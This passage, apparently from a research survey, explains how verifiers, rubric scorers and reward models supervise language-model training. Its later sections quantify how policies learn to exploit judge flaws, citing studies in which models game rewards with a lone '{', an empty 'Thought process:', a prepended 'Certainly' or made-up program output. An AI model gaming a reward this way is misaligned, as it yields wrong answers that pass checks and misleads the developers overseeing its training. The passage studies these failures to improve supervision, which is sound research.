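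Wu, Li and colleagues found that tests of code generation are mostly in Python, while public data on vulnerabilities are mostly in C and C++. Python can therefore be a high-resource language for writing code but a lower-resource one for finding security flaws. The greater amount of vulnerability data may have helped GPT-4o in C and C++, but it does not explain why the model did best in Go.

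## Verifiers and judges in subjects without easily checked answers

A verifier can check a program by running it and comparing its output with the expected one, but it can't check a legal argument, a diagnosis or a research plan this way. Even for code, reward models judge speed and security less accurately than correctness. Some subjects would be harder to check automatically than others even if every user wrote in English.

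### What replaces a rule

A rule can check an answer when the right answer can take only a few forms, like the final number in an algebra problem. A diagnosis is harder to check, because "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition and a careful doctor may list several possibilities. Competent lawyers argue both sides of a case, so a legal argument often has no single right answer to compare it with. Nobody knows whether a research plan will work until someone carries it out.

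Developers replace rule-based checks in several ways. In *reference comparison*, a model judges whether the answer from the model being trained means the same as an expert's. In *step-by-step scoring*, a model checks each step of the reasoning, which can reveal a mistake even when the conclusion looks plausible. A model can also score the answer against an expert's *rubric*, as developers have done to train medical models.

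For example, a rubric for a question about crushing chest pain might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 3 for mentioning a heart attack and 2 for asking about allergies before suggesting aspirin. If $w_i$ is the number of points for item $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the judge finds the item and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An answer with the first two items scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. It would still score 0.8 if it also told the patient to take a dangerous drug, unless the rubric had an item about that. The accuracy of the score therefore depends on which items the expert lists and how well the judge reads the answer.

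### Short answers outside mathematics

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, measured how much accuracy a rule-based verifier loses outside mathematics. They took 50 mathematics problems and 50 general questions from many subjects, each with several model responses, and had people mark every response right or wrong. They then calculated each verifier's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it scores a right response higher than a wrong one (a tie counts as half). A perfect verifier gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

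Suppose a question has two right responses and two wrong ones, and a rule accepts only one of the right ones. There are four ways to pair a right response with a wrong one. The accepted response beats both wrong ones, and the rejected right response ties with both, so the AUC is (2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. For any verifier that only passes or fails responses, the AUC depends on the two error rates:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \frac{\text{false-acceptance rate} + \text{false-rejection rate}}{2}$$

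The rule and a verifier trained to compare answers in many subjects had these results:

| Verifier | AUC, mathematics | AUC, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Trained verifier | 0.92 | 0.69 |

By the formula, the rule's two error rates add up to 10% in mathematics and 78% on general questions. Yu and colleagues found that the rule mostly erred by rejecting right answers in unexpected wording. If it never accepted a wrong answer, it must have rejected about 78% of the right answers to general questions. The trained verifier did better on general questions but was still poor, mostly because it misunderstood complex responses or produced verdicts that the software could not read. There were only 50 questions of each kind, so the small difference between the two verifiers in mathematics is weak evidence that either is better.

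Yu and colleagues propose using the policy's own probabilities as the reward, because good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. They take the policy's reasoning, replace its final answer with the reference answer, and measure the probability the policy assigns to each token of the reference. The reward is the average of these probabilities minus the average without any reasoning.

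The reward is the average of the token probabilities because multiplying them makes it too sensitive to one unusual word. If the probabilities of three tokens are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, their product is 0.0063 and their average is 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55.

This reward separated right from wrong responses better than the trained verifier did in both mathematics and general questions, even when the probabilities came from a model with only half a billion parameters. The gains in training were smaller. With Qwen2.5 7B as the policy, the average score on four general tests was 56.1% with the new reward and 54.7% with a rule-based reward. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 48.5% and 44.4%. A rule whose errors are mostly false rejections leaves many good answers unrewarded, but the answers it rewards are usually right,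 so the policy can still learn from it.

The method still needs a reference answer for every question. It also relies on the policy's probabilities, so it may work less well in a subject or language where those probabilities are poor.

### Mathematical answers that are not numbers

Rule-based verifiers can also fail in mathematics. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, studied problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, all of which can be written in many ways. The popular rule-based verifier math-verify treated $-4ni$ and $-4in$ as different because the symbols were in a different order and the two answers used different typesetting commands for $i$.

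To test verifiers on hard cases, Aggarwal and colleagues collected 200 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 model disagreed. Two people labelled each answer, and the researchers kept the 168 on which the labels matched. Math-verify was right in 5.95% of these cases and o3 in 94.05%. The test leaves out every case where the two verifiers agreed, so 94% is not math-verify's overall error rate. Math-verify made both kinds of error. The published figures imply that it rejected 70 of the 75 answers that were equivalent to the reference answer and accepted 88 of the 93 that were not.

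Aggarwal and colleagues then trained copies of a small model, Qwen3 4B Base, with three different verifiers. One set of training problems, DeepScaleR, has mostly numerical answers. The other, the Principia Collection, has only mathematical objects. The table gives the average score on a range of mathematics and science tests, where the untrained model scored 13.3%:

| Verifier used in training | Agreement with people on the 168 hard cases | Score after numerical problems | Score after mathematical objects |
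|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rule) | 6.0% | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier (1.5 billion parameters) | 82.7% | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of verifier made a difference of less than 2 points for numerical problems but 22 points for mathematical objects. Training on mathematical objects with general-verifier made the model worse. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, fell from 12.5% to 0.4%.

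Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can badly damage training. False acceptances may be the reason, though the researchers did not test this. On the hard cases, about one in six of the answers that general-verifier accepted was wrong, compared with one in 35 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage because it had written the problems and their reference answers. But the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier also improved on existing tests with numerical and multiple-choice answers, so the gain is not just agreement with GPT-OSS-120B's own answers.

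A verifier's average accuracy is a poor predictor of how well training will work for a particular kind of answer. The same general-verifier worked well for numerical problems but very badly for matrices and equations.

### Scoring steps or whole solutions

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete solution, whereas a process reward model scores each step and combines the scores, often by taking the lowest. Process models seem to offer more information, and earlier work in mathematics found them more accurate. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, tested whether they are more accurate across 14 subjects, including law and health.

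They built two versions of each kind of reward model. One outputs a score directly, and the other writes an assessment before its verdict. A policy model wrote many solutions to each question from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer choices per question, and the reward model chose the best.

| Reward model | Result across the 14 subjects | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, direct score | About the same as process with direct score | 0.0005 |
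| Process, direct score | About the same as outcome with direct score | 0.0005 |
| Outcome, written assessment | Best overall | 0.0571 |
| Process, written assessment | Worst overall | 0.0306 |

Lee and colleagues found that in mathematics, as in earlier work, process models outperformed outcome models when both output a score directly. This advantage disappeared outside mathematics, where the outcome model that writes an assessment gave the most consistent gains.

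Long solutions are part of the reason. If a process model correctly passes 97% of good steps and its errors are independent, it passes every step in 86% of correct five-step solutions but in only 40% of correct thirty-step solutions. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain assumptions, a process model's expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a fixed limit. Their measurements fit this result, with process models losing much more accuracy than outcome models as solutions got longer.

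Process models also handle corrected mistakes badly. Developers usually train them to treat every step after the first wrong one as wrong, but a policy may later correct its mistake. In a mathematics test with steps labelled by people, 15.3% of the solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer, and process models did particularly badly on these. To check whether outcome models did well just by recognising the right final answer, Lee and colleagues replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome models' accuracy fell sharply, which means they were using the reasoning too.

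Labelling steps is expensive in law or medicine, so Lee and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, label them. When they deliberately added wrong step labels to mathematics data, the process model with direct scores lost a lot of accuracy. The version with written assessments was less affected, but its training set included an assessment only if every step verdict matched the labels. This filter removed many long solutions and left 94,156 assessments, compared with 171,780 for the outcome model. Relaxing the filter and relabelling the steps with a stronger model let more long solutions through but did not improve the results.

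Written assessments helped most where training data were scarce. On separate medical and legal tests, both models that wrote assessments did much better than those that only gave scores. When Lee and colleagues trained models on a single subject, the score-only models also lost a lot of accuracy, while those that wrote assessments lost little. The extra computation may therefore be worthwhile for a subject with few labelled examples. But all of this evidence comes from questions with known answers, so it does not show how well these models would assess a full legal argument.

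### Training requests and rewards

Developers often train with a verifier on mathematics and with a reward model on conversation. If the resulting models differ, the cause could be the requests or the reward. To separate the two, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used the same algorithm to train copies of Qwen3 4B Base on 5,000 requests each. They varied the type of request (mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects or ordinary conversation) and the source of the reward (a verifier or a reward model).

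The last two columns give the share of comparisons that the model won on two tests of open-ended requests, with another model as the judge (all figures %):

| Training requests | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Rule | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
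| Web questions | Trained verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Mathematics and code scores improved by similar amounts regardless of the requests or reward used in training. Training on conversation raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did, even though the reward model was given no reference answers. But the quality of open-ended responses improved most when a reward model was combined with conversational requests. When all the requests were mathematics problems, replacing the rule-based reward with a reward model made little difference to that quality.

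Training on more questions with the verifier did not close the gap. General-Reasoner 4B, which other researchers had trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions, won only 30.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.

Training with a verifier improved open-ended answers much less than training with a reward model did, but it did not make them worse than the original model's. These results fit neglect of open-ended subjects better than displacement of the model's existing skill in them. A developer who trains only on easily checked subjects should therefore expect open-ended subjects to lag behind.

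The size of the gap depends on the judge. When Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced Qwen2 72B as the judge, the model trained on conversation won 21.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 and the one trained on mathematics with a rule won 8.9%. The order stayed the same, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13. Both tests also measure which answer a judge prefers, so they are weak evidence about whether medical or legal advice is correct. The reward model and the judge may give high scores to the same persuasive mistakes.

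### Judging research proposals

A research proposal often has no reference answer. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses reviewers' opinions instead. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a major conference, with reviewers' soundness scores.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher will prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four reading each one. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

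People often disagreed too. Before discussion, researchers agreed with each other's preferences only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but many came from different expectations about what an experiment would find or different views of what matters, which more careful reading would not settle.

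According to Anthropic's summary of the work, human judgement has to serve as the correct answer for such tasks, so the researchers looked for cases where people agree. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher scored at least 2 points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would match these labels 77% of the time.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The other models all scored within that range. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, so more reasoning seemed to help.

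Two of the models' errors look fixable. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had inspired it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

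The 77% figure applies to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference, so people would agree less often on ordinary proposals. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers seemed to have had only about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time and information. Still, a developer who used one of these models to reward research proposals would give the policy close to random feedback.

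### The same capability gap in different tasks

A supervisor's general capability does not determine how well it can supervise a particular task. Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They rated models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On this scale, the expected score of the weaker player is

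$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

where $d$ is the gap between the two ratings. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%.

Each model has a general rating and a separate rating for each task. The task rating rises with the general rating, but at a different rate for each task, and it levels off for models that are very weak or very strong at the task. The same difference in general rating between two models can therefore produce a small difference in their ratings on one task and a large difference on another.

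Engels and colleagues also considered supervising in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps check the next. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated the following chances of success:

| Task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden opponents | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

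Supervision was about five times as likely to succeed in debate as in finding backdoors. This ratio comes from curves fitted to a limited set of models and games, so it does not reliably predict how supervision will perform in real systems. It still shows why a developer who tests a supervisor on one task cannot assume it will work equally well on another.

### Experts who rule out answers in their own field

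Some questions require more knowledge than any one expert has. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but may still be able to rule out the heart as the cause. *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a way to use such statements, called *complementary labels*, which identify one wrong answer without giving the right one.

Suppose each case has $K$ possible diagnoses in different fields, and a hospital sends the case to a randomly chosen specialist. If the true diagnosis lies elsewhere, the specialist rules out the option in their own field. When every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out, the labels are enough to estimate a model's accuracy:

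$$\hat{A} = 1 - (K - 1)\,q$$

Here $q$ is the share of cases in which the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out. For example, suppose that specialists rule out one of four options in each of 1,000 cases, without having to know the right diagnosis, and that the model chose the ruled-out option 80 times. Each wrong choice has a one-in-three chance of being ruled out, so the model was probably wrong about 240 times, and its estimated accuracy is 76%.

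But each complementary label contains less information than an ordinary one. In this example, a developer would need about 3.6 times as many complementary labels for an equally precise estimate, and with ten options, about 11.5 times as many. The paper also gives ways to combine a few ordinary labels with many complementary ones.

Complementary labels can also guide training. If a supervisor rejects only the option that the specialist ruled out, its false-rejection rate is zero as long as the specialist is right. With four options, its false-acceptance rate is 67%, because two of the three wrong answers pass. Right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The paper reports that such labels could evaluate language models without reference answers, and that an automatic search guided by them designed AI agents that performed better.

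The estimate becomes biased if some wrong options are more likely to be ruled out than others. If specialists mostly rule out diagnoses that the model would never choose, $q$ will be too low and the model will look more accurate than it is. Assigning cases to specialists at random helps prevent this, but hospitals normally send patients with chest pain to cardiologists. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers, which is often possible for a diagnosis but usually not for a legal argument or research plan.

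## How training finds the errors of an uneven supervisor

Most of the error rates reported so far come from fixed sets of answers. In training, the policy writes the answers, and each round of rewards changes what it writes next. A mistake that a supervisor makes on one answer in a thousand can become its most common mistake if the policy learns to produce that kind of answer. Error rates also change as the policy improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites one verifier whose false-acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model writing the answers became stronger.

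### From scores to changes in the policy

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made popular. It works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one request, often eight.
2. The supervisor scores each answer, for example 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score.
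4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which measures how spread out they are. This gives each answer's *advantage*.
5. It adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative advantage become less likely. A larger advantage produces a larger adjustment.

If $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\bar{r}$ the average score and $s$ the standard deviation, the advantage is

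$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Suppose the supervisor accepts a share $q$ of eight answers. The average score is $q$, so an accepted answer is $1-q$ above average and a rejected one is $q$ below it. The squared differences add up to $8q(1-q)$. The usual formula for the standard deviation divides this sum by 7 and takes the square root. The advantage of an accepted answer is therefore

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

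| Answers accepted | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none rejected |

In GRPO, an accepted answer has more than four times as much influence when it is the only accepted answer in its group as when it is one of six accepted answers. GRPO treats correct answers and errors identically if the supervisor accepts them, so it amplifies whatever the supervisor accepts.

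### When no signal arrives

When all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A supervisor that rejects every Swahili answer, or accepts every one, therefore teaches the policy nothing about Swahili, which results in neglect. Displacement requires the supervisor to accept some bad answers while rejecting others.

When the policy is weak, every answer in a group often fails. *Selective Left-Shift* trains small models in rare programming languages, including Ballerina, a language for cloud services. Before training, Qwen3 8B solved 4.4% of a set of fairly easy Ballerina problems. If the problems were all equally hard, all eight answers would fail in about 70% of groups. The real share would be higher because the problems vary in difficulty.

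*Selective Left-Shift* addressed this problem by first training the model on fewer than 1,000 solutions that had passed their tests. This raised its success rate to 56.0%, so most groups would contain both passes and failures. GRPO then raised success on harder contest problems from 9.9% to 25.0%, but lowered it on the easier set to 49.7%. The Fortran training in *Agnostics* showed that a low success rate does not always prevent learning.

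Neglect can also arise because developers measure and reward other things. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem in employment contracts. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. In their model, a teacher has limited effort to divide between basic skills and creative thinking, and finds an hour on one as tiring as an hour on the other. Only the time spent on basic skills raises the teacher's pay, so any bonus for test scores leads the teacher to put no effort into creative thinking.

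They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on their assumption that people willingly do some work without extra pay.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies the argument to AI. A developer can easily reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it is hard to reward the car for accommodating other drivers. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a mathematical version. They assume that a model behaves as if it gave each aspect of quality the weight

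$$\tilde{w} = \lambda r + (1 - \lambda) w$$

where $w$ is how much the developer cares about that aspect, $r$ is how strongly the evaluation rewards it and $\lambda$ is how far the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. If the evaluation ignores an aspect, $r$ is zero.

For example, suppose a developer cares equally about English and Swahili, so $w$ is 1 for both, but evaluates only English. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 1 for English, the weights are 1 for English and 0.5 for Swahili. If quality in each language grows with the square root of effort, the model puts 80% of its effort into English and 20% into Swahili, although the developer would prefer an equal split.

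Wang and Huang call this reward hacking and consider it inevitable, but in this example Swahili is neglected because the effort goes elsewhere, and no bad Swahili answer earns a reward. Their proof also assumes that the budget of effort is fixed and that each aspect of quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. The second assumption often fails for language models, because training on one kind of task can improve another, as Yin, Fu and colleagues found with conversation and mathematics. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this. In their model, rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive if work on it makes the unmeasured task easier. The theory thus predicts neglect of Swahili only to the extent that English and Swahili compete for the policy's capacity.

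### Random and systematic errors

The effect of a supervisor's errors depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. Suppose first that the errors are random. The supervisor then accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones by

$$J = 1 - \text{false-acceptance rate} - \text{false-rejection rate}$$

If the two error rates are 5% and 10% in English, $J$ is 0.85. If they are 40% and 20% in Swahili, $J$ is 0.40, so the training signal is less than half as strong. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such errors, random errors mainly slow learning when $J$ is above zero and reverse it when $J$ is below zero.

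Experiments only partly agree. In a study described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5 7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that rate.

Many real errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some feature of the answer. A judge that misreads the Swahili word for salt makes the same mistake each time the word appears. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors by using a deliberately damaged verifier to train two models to add and subtract decimal numbers.

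One version of the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any answer containing "python". Accuracy reached about 86% with a correct verifier, stopped rising at about 64% with the "Certainly" version, and fell below 1% with the "python" version. The models mostly added "Certainly" to the start of an otherwise sensible calculation. To use "python", they wrote a program they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues found that a phrase the verifier accepts causes collapse if the model uses it often and answers containing it are usually worse than average. Harmful phrases that the model rarely used tended to disappear during training.

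The supervisor's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. One damaged verifier accepted any number close enough to the right answer, whether too high or too low. Training stalled once almost every answer passed. When Egashira and colleagues limited the accepted errors to one side of the right answer, the verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the results were worse. They suggest that the one-sided errors taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

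### Exposure

A policy cannot learn to exploit an error unless it sometimes produces the bad output and the supervisor sometimes accepts it. That is why exposure multiplies the two rates. If the policy writes $N$ answers per training step, produces a certain flaw with propensity $p$, and the supervisor accepts that flaw at rate $f$, then the flaw initially earns an average of

$$N \times p \times f$$

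rewards per step.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first. They used 14 patterns known to fool judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 mathematics problems to measure the false-acceptance rates of seven judges.

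The policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Lyu and colleagues therefore made three starting policies by training it briefly on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these percentages rotated across the three policies. They then sampled answers from each starting policy to measure how often it produced each pattern.

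GRPO training lasted 300 steps, with eight answers to each of 32 problems per step, or 256 answers in all. The judge supplied the only reward, while a hidden checker recorded which answers were really correct. There were 36 main runs:

- Twenty-four runs combined four judges, three starting policies and two sets of problems, one hard and one easy.
- Nine runs tested three further judges on the hard problems.
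- Three control runs used a policy that had not seen the patterns.

A pattern counted as exploited when wrong answers of that kind, accepted by the judge, rose by at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, gave its highest value to the pattern that the policy exploited first:

| Measure | Correct predictions |
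|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-acceptance rate nor the highest propensity. Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns the policy would exploit at all, with an AUC of 0.97 compared with 0.94 for the false-acceptance rate alone.

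A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as a correct answer to 63% of problems, while the other accepted it for 13%.

Exposure also helped predict when exploitation would start. The exploited patterns had received between 234 and 804 rewards when it started, so exploitation of a pattern with twice the exposure began in roughly half the time. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewards per step.

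Lyu and colleagues did six further runs with only two patterns each and recorded their predictions in advance. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six. In one run, the policy initially produced "{" in 2.5% of answers and the judge accepted 69% of those, for an exposure of 4.3. "Thought process:" initially appeared in only 0.7% of answers, but the judge accepted 86% of those, for an exposure of 1.5. The policy began to exploit "{" at step 40 and "Thought process:" ten steps later. By the end of the run, "Thought process:" had replaced "{".

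This later takeover happened because, under GRPO, a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. Once most answers were "{", the average acceptance rate approached 69%, which favoured a pattern accepted 86% of the time. Starting exposure therefore predicts the first exploited flaw better than the final one.

Blocking a known flaw did not prevent exploitation. The researchers repeated an earlier experiment in four runs, adding a rule that rejected one pattern. The policy exploited another pattern in all four runs, and exposure predicted which pattern in three of them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern exploited first in the original experiment, it delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

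The experiment is good evidence that both propensity and false acceptance matter, but it does not show how often exploitation arises naturally. The researchers had to teach the policy the patterns first, and the control runs showed no exploitation. All the results come from one small policy, mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and already known patterns.

Training settings also affect how soon a model learns to exploit errors in its supervision. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 coding runs with two deliberate loopholes and measured how long it took for at least half of the answers to be hacks. A policy that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. Generating more answers per request and ordering the problems from easy to hard both made it happen earlier. Reordering the same problems could almost double the training time before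 this point.

### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems. The original policy solved about 17% of these and 76% of the easy ones. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones.

The judges accepted the same share of pattern-matching answers, 14.7%, on hard and easy problems. But each acceptance counted for more on hard problems, because acceptances there were rarer. Early in training, the judges vulnerable to exploitation accepted about one in five of all answers to hard problems and nearly two in three answers to easy ones. By the advantage formula, an accepted answer to a hard problem therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence as an accepted answer to an easy one.

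The group average also affects whether GRPO reinforces a pattern. A pattern that the judge accepts 50% of the time does better than average when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but worse than average when it accepts 65%. GRPO would therefore tend to discourage the pattern on easy problems, where the average is higher. Some patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 never became common on the easy problems.

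Dividing by the standard deviation explains only part of the effect. Under Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits that step, an accepted answer to a hard problem would still have had about twice the influence of an accepted answer to an easy one. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole result.

### A flaw in two languages

Suppose a developer trains one policy on medical questions in English and another on the same questions in Swahili, with 256 answers per step in each run. In English, 1% of the answers omit the dose and claim instead that a doctor has approved the advice. The judge accepts 2% of these, so the policy is rewarded for this flaw about once every 20 steps (256 × 0.01 × 0.02 ≈ 0.05 times per step).

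In Swahili, the flaw appears in 0.5% of answers, but the judge accepts 60% of those answers. The judge therefore rewards an average of 256 × 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.77 flawed answers per step, 15 times as many as in English. A developer who looked only at how often the policy produced the flaw would worry about English first.

An exposure of 0.77 is still below 1.92, the lowest at which a pattern became sharply more frequent in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. With the same judge, the Swahili policy would reach 1.92 if 1.25% of its answers contained the flaw. That figure comes from 300-step runs with one small policy, so it is not a general safety limit.

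The languages' shares of the training data also matter. If a run used 90% English and 10% Swahili requests, the flaw would earn 0.046 rewards per step in English and 0.077 in Swahili. It would still earn more in Swahili, but the ratio would fall from 15 to less than 2. Adding Swahili requests without improving the judge would give the flaw more chances to be rewarded.

In weak languages, supervision may be lax and prompts may also be hard. If the judge accepts six of eight English answers but only one of eight Swahili answers, an accepted error in Swahili influences training more than four times as much as one in English. This is an inference, because Lyu and colleagues did not compare languages.

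A judge that is lax about all Swahili answers would partly offset this effect by raising the group average. Suppose 15% of Swahili answers are correct and the judge accepts 90% of those. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong answers, it accepts about 18% of all answers, and an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.0. If it accepts 40% of the wrong answers, it accepts about 48% of all answers, and the advantage falls to about 1.0. The most exploitable judge would therefore reject most wrong Swahili answers but accept one particular kind.

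### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

The average reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a supervisor accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. At first it accepts half of all answers, and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. After the model is trained further, the supervisor accepts 52% of answers, and 24% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen, but only 39.5% of all answers are now correct.

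Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. If $a$ is the share of answers that the supervisor accepts and $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of all answers that are correct is $a(1-h)$. It falls when

$$a\,\dot{h} > (1-h)\,\dot{a}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss from errors replacing correct answers among the accepted ones, and the right side is the gain from more answers being accepted.

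Two effects determine whether $h$ grows. First, accepted errors that are already common contribute more to the update, which strengthens them further. Second, what the policy learns can itself raise or lower $h$. For example, if correct answers sound more confident than rejected ones, and accepted errors sound more confident still, then an update that makes the policy sound more confident favors accepted errors most.

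In the simplest case, a request has three possible answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. The policy can adjust the probability of each separately, except that they must add up to 100%. Training then makes the accepted error more likely relative to the correct answer whenever the error is already the more likely of the two. This could happen in a language in which the policy is weak. In the earlier example of a weaker policy with an unchanged verifier, more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong. Real language models have no such fixed threshold, because a change that affects one answer also affects others.

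Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2 0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each request included a hint with the right ending but a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

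They prove that nobody can reliably detect such errors from the training record alone. The record of requests, answers and rewards would look exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. A developer needs other information, such as an independent check of some answers. In the digit experiment, checking a quarter of the accepted answers and using the results to correct the updates raised accuracy to 95.2%. The theory assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer and does not change during training.

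### When the policy can choose its language

When a request requires a Swahili answer, all eight answers in the group should be in Swahili, so GRPO compares them only with one another. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every Swahili answer, subtracting the group average removes it. Training can still make a flaw more common in Swahili answers, and what the policy learns from them can affect its answers in other languages.

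If the policy can choose its language, the bonus affects training. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested reward models that score Ukrainian higher than English. With such a model, a single Ukrainian answer in a group of English ones could get a large advantage even if it was no better. The same could happen when a user requests a program without naming the programming language.

Policies can also often reason in a language other than the problem's, because many verifiers check only the final answer. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tested this by training small models on mathematics problems translated into five languages. After training on Ukrainian problems, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's words written in Ukrainian fell from about 83% to 0.3%, and nearly all the rest were in English. The model's accuracy on the Ukrainian test problems rose by 17 points to 70.9%.

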